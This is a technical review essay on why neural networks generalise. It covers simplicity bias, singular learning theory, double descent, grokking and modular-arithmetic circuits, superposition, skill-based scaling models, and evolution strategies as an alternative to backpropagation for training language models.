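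*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) proves that the total loss of a mixture of this kind can exceed that of any one of its members by only a fixed amount, which makes such mixtures attractive. A predictor's loss on each outcome, in bits, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome, and its total loss is the sum of these over time. The mixture gives every sequence at least the probability that a member gives it times that member's weight, so the mixture's total loss exceeds the member's by at most minus the base-2 logarithm of the weight. A member with a 1,000-bit program has weight $2^{-1000}$, so the mixture loses at most 1,000 bits more than that member, however long the sequence runs.

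An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that no computable substitute can match the full mixture. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by running the predictor and always choosing a next bit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. The predictor never does better than chance on this sequence. Every computable learner, including every neural network, therefore fails to learn some computable patterns. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that different computable approximations to the ideal don't always converge on the same predictions, so they can't all have the universality claimed for it.

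Some researchers think that training a network is in effect a search for a short program that explains the data. If so, deep learning resembles Solomonoff induction but is tractable. On this view, a network trained on real labels finds a short program that also works on new cases, while one trained on random labels ends up with what is in effect a long lookup table, because no shorter program fits. Adding parameters makes longer programs available, but the search still favours short ones, so bigger networks need not generalise worse. Some trained networks do contain recognisable algorithms, and Barak and colleagues saw a late switch from memorising to generalising, known as grokking.

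The hypothesis needs a definition of which program a given setting of continuous weights implements, and nobody has a satisfactory one. It also has yet to explain how gradient descent, which only uses the slope of the loss at the current weights, could favour short programs, when every known direct search for them takes exponential time or worse. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* claims only "an interesting qualitative similarity" between the two methods.

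The similarity fails for sparse parity, which has a short description but is very hard for gradient descent to learn. In a language with a word for parity, about 80 bits are enough to specify which 10 of the 1,000 input bits matter, but gradient descent needs on the order of $10^{30}$ measurements to find them. So networks can't be biased towards short programs in general, but at most towards those that training can build up gradually.

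### Most random weights compute something simple

The training loss has no term for simplicity, so a preference for simple functions must come from something else, possibly the way weights map to functions. Many settings of the weights compute the same function. If simple functions have far more settings than complicated ones, a search that stops at the first setting that fits the data will probably find a simple function.

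A single unit with two inputs shows a little of this. Let each input be +1 or −1, and let the unit answer yes when $b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ is positive, with $b$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ drawn at random from the same bell curve. There are 16 yes-or-no functions of two bits, so each would have a 6.25% chance if all were equally likely. Instead, "always yes", "always no" and the four functions that copy or reverse one input each come up in 10.8% of draws, while each of the eight functions of the "and" or "or" type comes up in only 4.4%. A single unit cannot compute the remaining two, "exactly one of the inputs" and its opposite. When one of the three numbers is larger in size than the other two combined, it alone decides the answer, and the unit ignores at least one input. This happens quite often by chance.

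In 2018, Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis also drew random weights, for networks with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible input combinations, and so $2^{128}$, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, possible functions. If every function were equally likely, the same one would almost never appear twice. But random weights produced some functions repeatedly, and those functions were simple.

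The bias towards simple functions has to be strong, because each additional bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, and the many complex ones would outweigh a mild preference. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* finds the preference strong enough to offset that growth. The study also varied the spread of the random weights. A wide spread makes a network chaotic, so that small changes in the input scramble the output, and such networks had a weaker bias and generalised worse on simple targets. This experiment is better evidence than a correlation would be, although the results come mainly from small problems.

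If the map from weights to functions mostly explains why networks generalise, gradient descent should matter less than people usually assume. Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew random weights until some fit the training data, and the resulting networks generalised competitively.

### Volume and the path of training

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, offers an explanation of why simple solutions take up more of the space of possible weights. The two-weight network from the beginning of this report, $y = w_2\max(0, w_1x)$, shows the idea. We can draw both weights uniformly between −2 and 2 and measure what share of settings gives a loss below 0.01 for the input 2. If the correct output is 3, $w_1w_2$ must lie within 0.05 of 1.5, and only about 0.6% of settings qualify. If the correct output is 0, about 53% qualify, including every setting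 with a negative $w_1$, which switches the hidden unit off, and some others that come close enough to 0. The simpler function takes up more than 80 times the volume because $w_2$ can take any value when the hidden unit is off.

The theory makes this precise by asking how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance tightens. For settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum, the volume goes roughly as

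$$V(\epsilon) \propto \epsilon^{\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. In the first case above, only the product of the weights matters, and the perfect settings form a curve. Making the tolerance a hundred times tighter shrinks the area tenfold, so $\lambda$ is ½. If the data fixed both weights separately, the area would shrink a hundredfold and $\lambda$ would be 1.

Bayesian learning starts with a probability distribution over a network's possible weights and shifts probability towards those that fit the data better. A solution's share of the probability after $n$ examples falls roughly as $n^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is larger for solutions that constrain more of the network. If two solutions fit 10,000 examples equally well, but one has $\lambda = 10$ and the other $\lambda = 12$, the second ends up with a share about 100 million times smaller. Bayesian learning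 therefore favours simpler solutions without an added penalty for complexity.

This result does not fully explain the success of deep learning, for two reasons. First, tying down few weights is not the same as having a short program, and there is no general proof that the two go together. Second, gradient descent follows a path rather than sampling the whole weight space in proportion to volume. A 2024 forum post, *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, illustrates the second problem with two craters in the loss landscape. They look identical near the bottom, but a long valley leads into one of them, so training ends up there far more often. On this view, networks learn structures they can assemble in steps that each lower the loss. The post also argues that gradient descent is very far from both Solomonoff's ideal and the best practical learning method.

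Simon-Pepin Lehalleur, defending the other side, agrees that gradient descent does not carry out the global Bayesian process, and says nobody claims it does outside toy models. He expects the geometry of the loss landscape to govern which structures form during training. The contrast between staircase functions and bare parities favours the post's emphasis on paths, since the two can be about equally short to write down.

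### Other learners do it too

Wilson thinks that much of this puzzle has nothing to do with neural networks. He demonstrates this with a polynomial that has terms up to $x^{150}$, more than enough to pass through every data point. Training minimises the misfit plus a penalty

$$\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

on the coefficients $w_j$. With $\gamma = 2$, a coefficient of 1 costs 2 on $x$ and 1,024 on $x^{10}$, so the polynomial uses high powers only where the data demand them. It fits structured data sensibly, and it can also fit pure noise perfectly. Gaussian processes, which predict by comparing a new case with stored ones according to a fixed measure of similarity, reproduce the CIFAR-10 experiment with partly random labels. They fit every label and still do reasonably well on new photographs, with a steady decline as more labels become random.

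Benign overfitting means fitting noisy training data perfectly while still predicting well. *Deep learning* (2021), a review by Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin, explains how this can happen in linear models. The fitted function is the sum of a simple part, which makes the useful predictions, and a spiky part, which fits the noise at each training point but adds almost nothing between them. The spiky part has to be spread across a great many directions in the feature space, so the model needs a great many parameters.

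A simple model also makes a related phenomenon, double descent, less strange. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls, then rises as it approaches the size at which it can just fit the training data, and then falls again. Suppose the only training example has a true value of 1, and each input feature is a noisy reading of the true value. With one feature, exactly one weight fits. If the reading happens to be 0.1, that weight is 10, and the model predicts 12 for a new case with a reading of 1.2. With 100 features, infinitely many settings fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the one with the smallest weights. This solution spreads the weight over all the features, and for a new case whose true value is also 1 it typically predicts about 0.5, which is too low but a much smaller error than in the one-feature example.

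Physicists described double descent in 1989, and the 2019 paper that made it famous showed it in both neural networks and random forests, which average many decision trees. Some of those cases may partly result from how parameters are counted. Curth and colleagues, cited by Sterkenburg and colleagues, measured the effective number of parameters and found that the error curve returned to the traditional U shape for several other learners. They did not examine deep networks.

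Small weights do not explain generalisation in every case. Zhang and colleagues fitted handwritten digits with the smallest-weight solution and got 1.2% error. A standard preprocessing step halved the error, even though it increased the size of the weight vector from 220 to 390. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (2023) estimates that theorists understand about 95% of double descent, but considers the general question of when fitting noise does harm largely unsolved. In practice, fitting noise often does a small amount of harm.

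### When the simplest rule is the wrong one

Wilson, drawing on Goldblum and colleagues, thinks that networks and real data share a bias towards low complexity, which would explain why one design now works in so many fields. But in 2024, Damien Teney and colleagues drew random weights for many kinds of network and found that the preference for simple functions depends on components such as the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output), and so is not inherent in networks. The common activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, favours simple functions, but others can favour almost any level of complexity. In a 2025 paper, Teney's group argues that the usual bias is close to ideal for classifying images but a poor match for some other tasks, including learning from tables of data.

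This does not quite contradict the compression results of Goldblum and colleagues, since a network's bias can be good enough to beat guessing on tabular data and still be worse than a decision tree's. But it does mean that part of networks' apparently general ability to learn comes from a design choice that suits images, which engineers kept because it worked.

A preference for simple rules can also mislead a learner when the training data contain a shortcut. Suppose all the X-rays of sick patients in a training set come from one hospital, whose machine prints a small mark in the corner. "Look for the mark" and "look for the disease" both fit every example, but the first rule is much shorter. A learner with a strong simplicity bias will choose it and fail at the next hospital. The Occam bound doesn't apply there, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the training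 examples. A better algorithm with the same bias would only find the mark sooner. More varied data would help, as would prior knowledge that marks in corners don't cause disease.

### Learned features

Zhang and colleagues also report how different learners do on new CIFAR-10 photographs after fitting every training label, with no device to discourage memorisation. Some of these learners build their own features during training. Others apply a linear method to features that stay fixed:

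| Learner | Features | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Network with one hidden layer | learned | 51% |
| Network with three hidden layers | learned | 52% |
| Gaussian kernel on raw pixels | fixed | 54% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | learned | 76% |
| Linear method on 32,000 random convolutional filters | fixed | 83% |
| Small Inception (convolutional) | learned | 86% |

Learned features alone did not help here, since the two plain networks did slightly worse than a fixed measure of similarity between pixels. The big gain came from convolution, which applies the same small filter across the image and so builds in the assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Random convolutional filters came within three points of the trained Inception network. On this benchmark, in 2016, human designers had supplied most of the useful bias.

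CIFAR-10 is an easy test, though. Wilson notes that on ImageNet in 2012, deep convolutional networks beat the next best approaches by so much that they took over the field. He attributes much of what sets networks apart to their ability to learn features. A polynomial or a standard Gaussian process relies on a measure of similarity chosen in advance. Suppose the task is to judge how far a face is turned. Two different faces at the same angle can have very different pixels, so a method that compares pixels needs many examples close to every angle. A network can learn an internal description in which faces at similar angles lie close together, and can then judge a 60-degree turn after seeing only quite different angles.

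Networks appear to learn useful structure even while they memorise. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on photographs with random labels and then on new photographs with real ones. The first stage sometimes helped the second, so the networks must have learned something about the images themselves. Under other conditions it hindered the second stage, because the later layers had become too specialised.

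Polynomials, Gaussian processes and forests can also generalise after fitting their data perfectly, so this ability is no reason to rank networks above other kinds of model. The ability to learn features is a better reason, but Gaussian processes can also learn their measure of similarity, and some of the best versions use a neural network to do so. Networks seem special in how efficiently they learn features when there are thousands of inputs, and the theory of harmless memorisation explains little of that efficiency. None of the results that Bartlett, Montanari and Rakhlin review shows any benefit from depth, and Wilson concedes that it is not entirely clear why networks learn features so efficiently.

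## Inside trained networks: the computation they acquire

Theory gives reasons why a network might learn compact rules, but it can't show that a particular network has. To find out, researchers have to study the network's weights and internal activity and work out what computation it performs, which is the aim of mechanistic interpretability. They have found exact algorithms in some small networks and what look like loose collections of rules of thumb in some large ones.

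### How much room there is

A network large enough to store its whole training set can fit it without learning a rule. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured this storage capacity by training small transformers on random text. Transformers, the standard design for language models, use attention layers to carry information from one token to another and ordinary hidden layers to process it at each position. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits, with no pattern to learn.

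As the training set grew, the amount a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored at most 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits only raised the average from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

The smaller version of Llama 3 has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it can store 0.002 bits per training token. By the corrected scaling formula, even an ideal predictor would need about 2.6 more bits to determine each token. The model therefore can't memorise even a thousandth of its training text, and it has to use most of its parameters for information it can use more than once.

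The figure of 3.6 depends partly on the training. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts that each appeared 1,000 times, and half that for facts that appeared 100 times. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), Song and Ye found only 0.785 in two-layer transformers. All of these figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the information.

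Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, think that earlier studies stopped training too soon. They gave one-layer transformers up to 40,000 passes through a list of random facts and looked for the narrowest network that could learn the whole list. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. The internal weights can't hold all those facts, because random facts don't compress and each weight has a fixed number of bits. These weights exclude the embedding table, which stores a row of numbers for every name and grew with the number of facts in these experiments. So I doubt the result overturns an estimate of a few bits per parameter for the network as a whole.

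### From memorising to an algorithm

In arithmetic modulo 97, numbers wrap round to 0 after 96, as hours do on a clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on half of the 9,312 possible division problems modulo 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the inputs didn't show which numbers were close together. The transformer got nearly all the training problems right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until step 100,000, and it took nearly a million steps to get those problems right. This long delay between solving the training problems and solving the others is an extreme case of grokking.

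More computation could partly make up for less data. On a harder table, which combined rearrangements of five objects, the networks could reach perfect accuracy when trained on 25 to 30% of the entries, but each percentage point of data removed raised the training time by 40 to 50%. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most other settings. The networks failed on one cubic formula even when trained on 95% of its table.

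Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. Theirs was a one-layer transformer that added modulo 113, trained on 30% of the 12,769 pairs. It turned addition into rotation. The first layer represents each number $a$ by the cosine and sine of an angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network does this for five values of $k$: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The middle layers then add the two rotations. If $\theta$ is the angle for $a$ and $\phi$ the angle for $b$, they use the school identities

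$$\cos(\theta+\phi) = \cos\theta\cos\phi - \sin\theta\sin\phi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\phi) = \sin\theta\cos\phi + \cos\theta\sin\phi$$

and the output layer gives each candidate answer $c$ a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

For the right answer, every angle is a whole number of turns, so every cosine is 1 and the score is 5 if the five frequencies are weighted equally. For example, 60 + 70 is 17 modulo 113. The first frequency barely separates 17 from the wrong answer 25, because eight steps of 14/113 of a turn come to 112/113, almost a full circle, which gives 25 a cosine of 0.998. The cosines for 25 at the other four frequencies are −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42, which bring its score down to about 1.4.

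Nanda and colleagues checked this account by editing the network. Of its 512 hidden units, 433 closely followed a simple formula in a single frequency, and replacing their activity with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss a lot, while deleting everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The network did worse than uniform guessing when they removed the ten directions in the hidden layer's activity that carry the cosines and sines of the five frequencies.

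The researchers also used the five frequencies to see what happened before accuracy jumped. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised answers without using those frequencies. Over the next 8,000, it gradually built the trigonometric circuit, while its loss on new pairs stayed flat. Weight decay then removed the memorised answers, and the network started getting new pairs right only at that point. The networks that learned sparse parity made similar hidden progress.

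Nanda's networks never generalised without weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Power's million-step run had no weight decay, but it trained on random batches, and the noise from the batches may have regularised it.

Morris and colleagues found that a model's loss on new text began to fall when the training set outgrew the model's capacity. This roughly fits the idea that a network looks for a rule once it runs out of room to memorise. But Song and Ye found that small transformers often learned modular division without memorising it first, even when they had room to spare. They think that speed matters more than room. Memorising random labels took their models about $12e^{11.1f}$ passes, where $f$ is the fraction of the model's capacity that the labels fill. This comes to about 37 passes when the labels fill a tenth of the capacity and 3,100 when they fill half. A small network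 may therefore find the rule before it memorises the data, while a large one memorises first and groks later. The point where the time to memorise equals the time to find the rule tracks the start of grokking across different moduli, although with a consistent offset.

The delay isn't unique to neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. The more important discovery is the algorithm, which was not stated explicitly anywhere in the training data.

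### Parts that serve many purposes

Larger networks also contain recognisable computations. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Early units respond to edges and curves, and later ones to wheels, windows or fur. A car detector draws on units for windows, wheels and car bodies, arranged as they would be in a car. The same edge detectors help to recognise faces and buildings, so the network doesn't need a separate set for each of its 1,000 classes. These layers of features look a lot like the hierarchy in Daniely's theorem, although the network was trained with only one label per photograph.

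Language models contain a small circuit called an induction head, which continues repeated sequences. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Okafor" and later "Ada" again. One attention head attaches to each token a record of the token before it. At the second "Ada", another head attends to the token whose record contains "Ada", which is "Okafor", and raises the probability that "Okafor" comes next. The circuit works even for names that never appeared in training. Olsson and colleagues reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly early in training, just as models get much better at using earlier parts of a prompt.

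Some units have no single clear function. In the layer after its car detector, InceptionV1 spreads the signal for cars over units that mostly detect dogs. A network can store more features than it has units through superposition, which means giving each feature a direction in the space of unit activities and letting the directions overlap.

Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart. The next layer reads each feature by measuring how far the activity points in that feature's direction and replacing negative results with zero. If only the first feature is on, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which become the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are on, both read 0.5 instead of 1, and if all three are on, they cancel completely. When each feature is on in 1% of cases, independently of the others, two or more are on together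 in only about 1% of the cases where any feature is on. So adding the third feature causes few errors if features are rare.

With more units, the directions interfere less, because two random directions in $m$ dimensions have an average squared overlap of $1/m$. Liu argues in *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* that language models represent many more features than they have dimensions, and that the interference adds a term to the loss proportional to 1/width. If so, part of the benefit of a bigger model comes from reduced interference.

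### The most useful skills first

If a network's capacity is limited, it matters what the network learns first. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that knowledge comes in separate pieces, that a network either has a piece or lacks it, and that it learns the most frequently useful pieces first. Suppose the $k$-th most frequently useful piece helps in a fraction of cases proportional to $k^{-(\alpha+1)}$. The loss that remains after the network learns $n$ pieces is then roughly proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$, the same kind of power law found in scaling laws.

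With $\alpha = 1$, the most common skill is needed in 61% of cases, the second in 15%, and the $k$-th in 61% divided by $k^2$. Say that each case needs exactly one skill and adds 1 to the loss if the network lacks it. Say also that a skill takes up 1,000 parameters and that the network must see it used 100 times to learn it:

| Skills learned | Average loss | Parameters | Training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
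| 10 | 0.058 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 20 | 0.030 | 20,000 | 66,000 |
| 100 | 0.006 | 100,000 | 1.6 million |

The network learns each skill all at once, yet its average loss falls smoothly. Halving the loss takes twice the parameters but four times the data, because the next skills appear in it much less often.

On this account, much of a network's need for data comes from the data itself. A learner that needed to see each skill only 10 times would need a tenth of the examples in every row, but halving the loss again would still take four times the data.

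Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on a mixture of 500 sparse-parity puzzles, some much more common than others. Networks solved the puzzles roughly in order of frequency, each one suddenly, while the overall loss followed a smooth power law. This shows the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure. The pattern was less clear in the Pythia family of language models, where the loss on some tokens dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues suggest that most tokens draw on several skills.

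They also looked for the skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the weights of the smallest Pythia model. In one group, the tokens continued a numbered sequence. Group size fell with rank at a slope of −1.24 on logarithmic scales. The theory predicted −1.08, based on a scaling exponent of 0.083, and the uncertainty was at least 0.2. This is weak support, since the prediction depends heavily on how one fits the scaling law. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which separates out the loss that no model can remove, has a size exponent of 0.348. That exponent would predict a slope of −1.35, which fits the measurement about as well.

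The theory is less accurate for data. It predicts a data exponent of $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$, or 0.26 for the corrected formula, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. It proposes a "Domino" model in which the number of skills learned is proportional to the number of steps. This makes the two exponents equal, which is closer to the fitted values. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything comes in discrete pieces. They also treat skills as independent, although some surely build on others, as the steps of a staircase function do.

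### Algorithms or rules of thumb

Large language models don't seem to do arithmetic as cleanly as Nanda's network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues swapped internal activity between arithmetic prompts to find the units that affected the answers. Many of these units followed a simple rule, such as boosting certain answers when the result fell in a particular range. Nikankin and colleagues call this collection of rules a bag of heuristics. For 47 + 38, for example, one unit might favour answers in the eighties and another answers that end in 5, and together they would pick out 85. Disabling the units for a given rule hurt performance most on problems where the rule applied.

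In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reached a different conclusion about models of similar size. They found numbers arranged along a helix and evidence that the models add by rotation, much as Nanda's network does. The two accounts may be compatible because, like a bag of heuristics, the trigonometric algorithm combines cues that are unreliable separately, as the first frequency was for 17 and 25. It counts as an algorithm because its five cues together determine the answer in every case, whereas a bag of heuristics may fail in some cases.

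Rotation also appears in a diffusion model, a quite different kind of network that produces images by removing noise. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes how the model learned modular addition from pictures of numbers. It too grokked, and its internal features combined through the same trigonometric identities. But training doesn't always produce a single method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two algorithms that transformers learn for modular addition, known as "clock" and "pizza". *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) reports that a single network can run more than one algorithm in parallel.

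Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a network has learned the underlying law. Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted the planets' positions well. They then trained it further on a small amount of data about the forces acting on the planets, and searched for a formula that matched its force predictions. The formula differed from Newton's law of gravity and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The original task didn't require learning about forces. Kepler described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a network that extends ellipses can predict positions very well. But it will be of little use on a different physics problem, and will need new data for it.

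*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) raises a related worry. It compares small networks that each produce a single picture. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they found interesting. Others were trained by gradient descent to reproduce the same pictures. The outputs were nearly identical, but the internal representations differed. In the evolved network for a skull, changing one weight could open the mouth while leaving the rest of the picture intact. In the trained network, similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense. Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of representation fractured and entangled, and they suspect that large models have the same problem. However, training a network to copy one picture doesn't reward it for learning that mouths open, so the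 difference may be due more to the task than to gradient descent.

### Finding a rule and finding it cheaply

Nanda's circuit disproves the claim that networks can only store examples and blend them. Gradient descent built an exact procedure from fewer than a third of the cases, and the editing experiments leave little doubt that the network uses it. It is much harder to judge how often this happens in large models. Researchers tend to choose tasks with neat solutions they can recognise, and Nanda and colleagues say that even their tiny network took a lot of manual work to analyse. Where researchers find only heuristics, the network may also contain an algorithm they have missed.

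Finding a circuit also doesn't show whether another learner could have found the same rule from less data. For Power's division table, a solver could have done so if it knew that the table was division with the numbers' names scrambled. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of 5, so division amounts to subtracting exponents, and each training example becomes a linear equation. The solver could usually work out the names from a few hundred random examples by Gaussian elimination, the same method that beats networks at parity. Power's network used 4,656 examples and nearly a million steps, but it learned the table without being told what kind it was.

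## Experiments that swap the learner or the training method

Researchers can test whether another learner would have done as well on the same data by replacing one part of the usual method, such as the gradient, the learned features or the network itself, and measuring how much performance drops. This is more direct than looking inside a network, which doesn't show how another learner would have done.

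### Why gradients are cheap

A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes because it reuses its own intermediate results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so running it forwards takes a million multiplications. In the backward pass, sending the error signals at the outputs down to the layer below takes another million. The derivative for each weight is the error signal at its output times the activity at its input, so computing all the derivatives takes a million more. The backward pass therefore uses two million multiplications to compute a million derivatives, and the ratio is the same for a bigger layer.

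For a model with 7 billion parameters, the backward pass takes about 28 billion operations per token. Estimating the same gradient by finite differences, nudging one weight at a time, would take about $10^{20}$ operations.

Any method that gives up backpropagation has to manage with much less information, since a forward run on its own yields only a score.

### Evolution strategies

An evolution strategy (ES) nudges all the weights at once. At each step, it makes several copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each copy, and scores the copies on the task. It then changes the original weights by

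$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $\epsilon_i$ is the noise in copy $i$, $\alpha$ sets the step size, and $Z_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which the copy's score exceeds the average. If three copies score 40, 50 and 60, their values of $Z$ are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. The model moves towards the noise that made the best copy and away from the noise that made the worst.

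Earlier researchers had used 10,000 copies or more for models with a few million parameters, so ES looked hopeless for models a thousand times larger. But Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used only 30 copies to fine-tune language models with up to 8 billion parameters. (Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text, a stage called pretraining.) The task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement-learning methods that let a model generate answers and then use backpropagation to make the better answers more likely. Every method got the same number of scored training examples. Some of the accuracies, in per cent, were:

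| Model | Before fine-tuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

In most cases, ES matched the reinforcement-learning methods using less than a fifth as many scored examples. ES used the same settings throughout, while the reinforcement-learning methods had the advantage of settings tuned separately for each model.

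However, this result doesn't show that ES would beat backpropagation at predicting text, because PPO and GRPO, like ES, estimate the gradient from random samples. They have to do this because the reward in reinforcement learning depends on a whole generated answer. In ordinary supervised training, backpropagation computes the exact gradient of the loss on each batch. ES has a clearer advantage where backpropagation can't be applied in the usual way. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses ES for an objective that compares a model's answers to two separate prompts, which ordinary training on individual examples can't do.

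### Why thirty copies can be enough

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, work out how much of each ES step is useful. Suppose the score rises along a straight slope near the current weights. The value of $Z$ for a copy is then just the component $u$ of its noise in the uphill direction. Multiplying the noise by $Z$ gives $u^2$ in that direction, which averages 1, so the expected step uphill is $\alpha$ however many copies there are. In the other $d-1$ directions, where $d$ is the number of parameters, the noise from different copies partly cancels, leaving a sideways step of about

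$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{N}}$$

With 7 billion parameters and 30 copies, the model moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as it does uphill.

That can only work if the sideways movement does little harm. In their model, it lowers the score by $\alpha^2/2N$ times the sum of the curvatures in all directions. This loss is small if the score is nearly flat in most directions. Once enough copies make the loss negligible, adding more doesn't help. On a Sudoku task, the improvement per step levelled off at around 30 copies.

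For much of the training, nearly all the noisy copies scored worse than the original model, but the original kept improving. In a space with so many dimensions, random noise vectors all have almost the same length, so curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between copies, which still indicate which direction raises the score. Dailey and colleagues also tried moving only in the direction of the best copy. The model still improved, but less than with the weighted average.

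*Hyper-ES* (2026) is much more pessimistic about searching the full set of weights. It argues that nearly all the random noise is close to perpendicular to the useful direction, and that the irrelevant changes accumulate until training becomes unstable. The geometry is undisputed, but the accumulation is less harmful than this suggests. If the useful direction stays roughly the same, useful movement grows in proportion to the number of steps, while random movement grows only with its square root. Over 500 steps, the ratio of random to useful movement falls from 15,000 to about 700.

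*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares different numbers of copies on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, got worse late in training with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the results with 16, 32 and 64 copies were much closer together. More parameters apparently made the search easier, even though there was a larger space to search.

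In Dailey and colleagues' analysis of evolution strategies (ES), the useful part of each step is the part that points along the gradient, although they describe ES as a new paradigm, different from gradient descent. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) prove in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* that the expected ES update converges to the ordinary gradient as the number of parameters grows, provided the noise shrinks fast enough. ES therefore does not need backpropagation, but it still relies on the network having a gradient to follow.

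### Starting from random weights

All the language models in these fine-tuning experiments had already learned most of what they knew through backpropagation, so training from random weights is a harder test. Dailey and colleagues did this with 16 copies of a 60,000-parameter network that recognizes handwritten digits. Sarkar and colleagues did it with a small recurrent language model, which processes text one character at a time and carries a memory forward. Its weights were 8-bit integers, which are hard to train with gradient methods.

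With 1,048,576 copies, ES trained the model to a loss of 3.40 bits per byte on new text. A transformer of the same depth and width, trained by backpropagation with the same batch size, reached 3.58. But ES used about 180 times as many GPU-hours, and the transformer was a weak baseline because it was trained with plain SGD instead of a more elaborate optimiser such as Adam, as is normal. Both losses are high, since good language models get below 1 bit per byte on ordinary English. So ES can train a language model from scratch, but this experiment gives no reason to think it could do so competitively.

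Even random guessing can improve a pretrained model. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made up to 5,000 versions of a model by adding random noise to its weights, kept the 50 that scored best on a small training set, and chose each answer by a vote among them. For models with up to 8 billion parameters, this mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES with the same training compute, though each answer then took 50 times as much computation. A larger proportion of guesses helped in larger models.

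In a toy experiment by Gan and Isola, random changes to a network's weights produced good results only after pretraining. They trained a small network to continue several kinds of curve, including straight lines and sine waves, and then changed its weights at random. Some of the changed networks continued a particular straight line well. When they started from an untrained network instead, small random changes barely affected its predictions, and none of the changed networks came close to the line.

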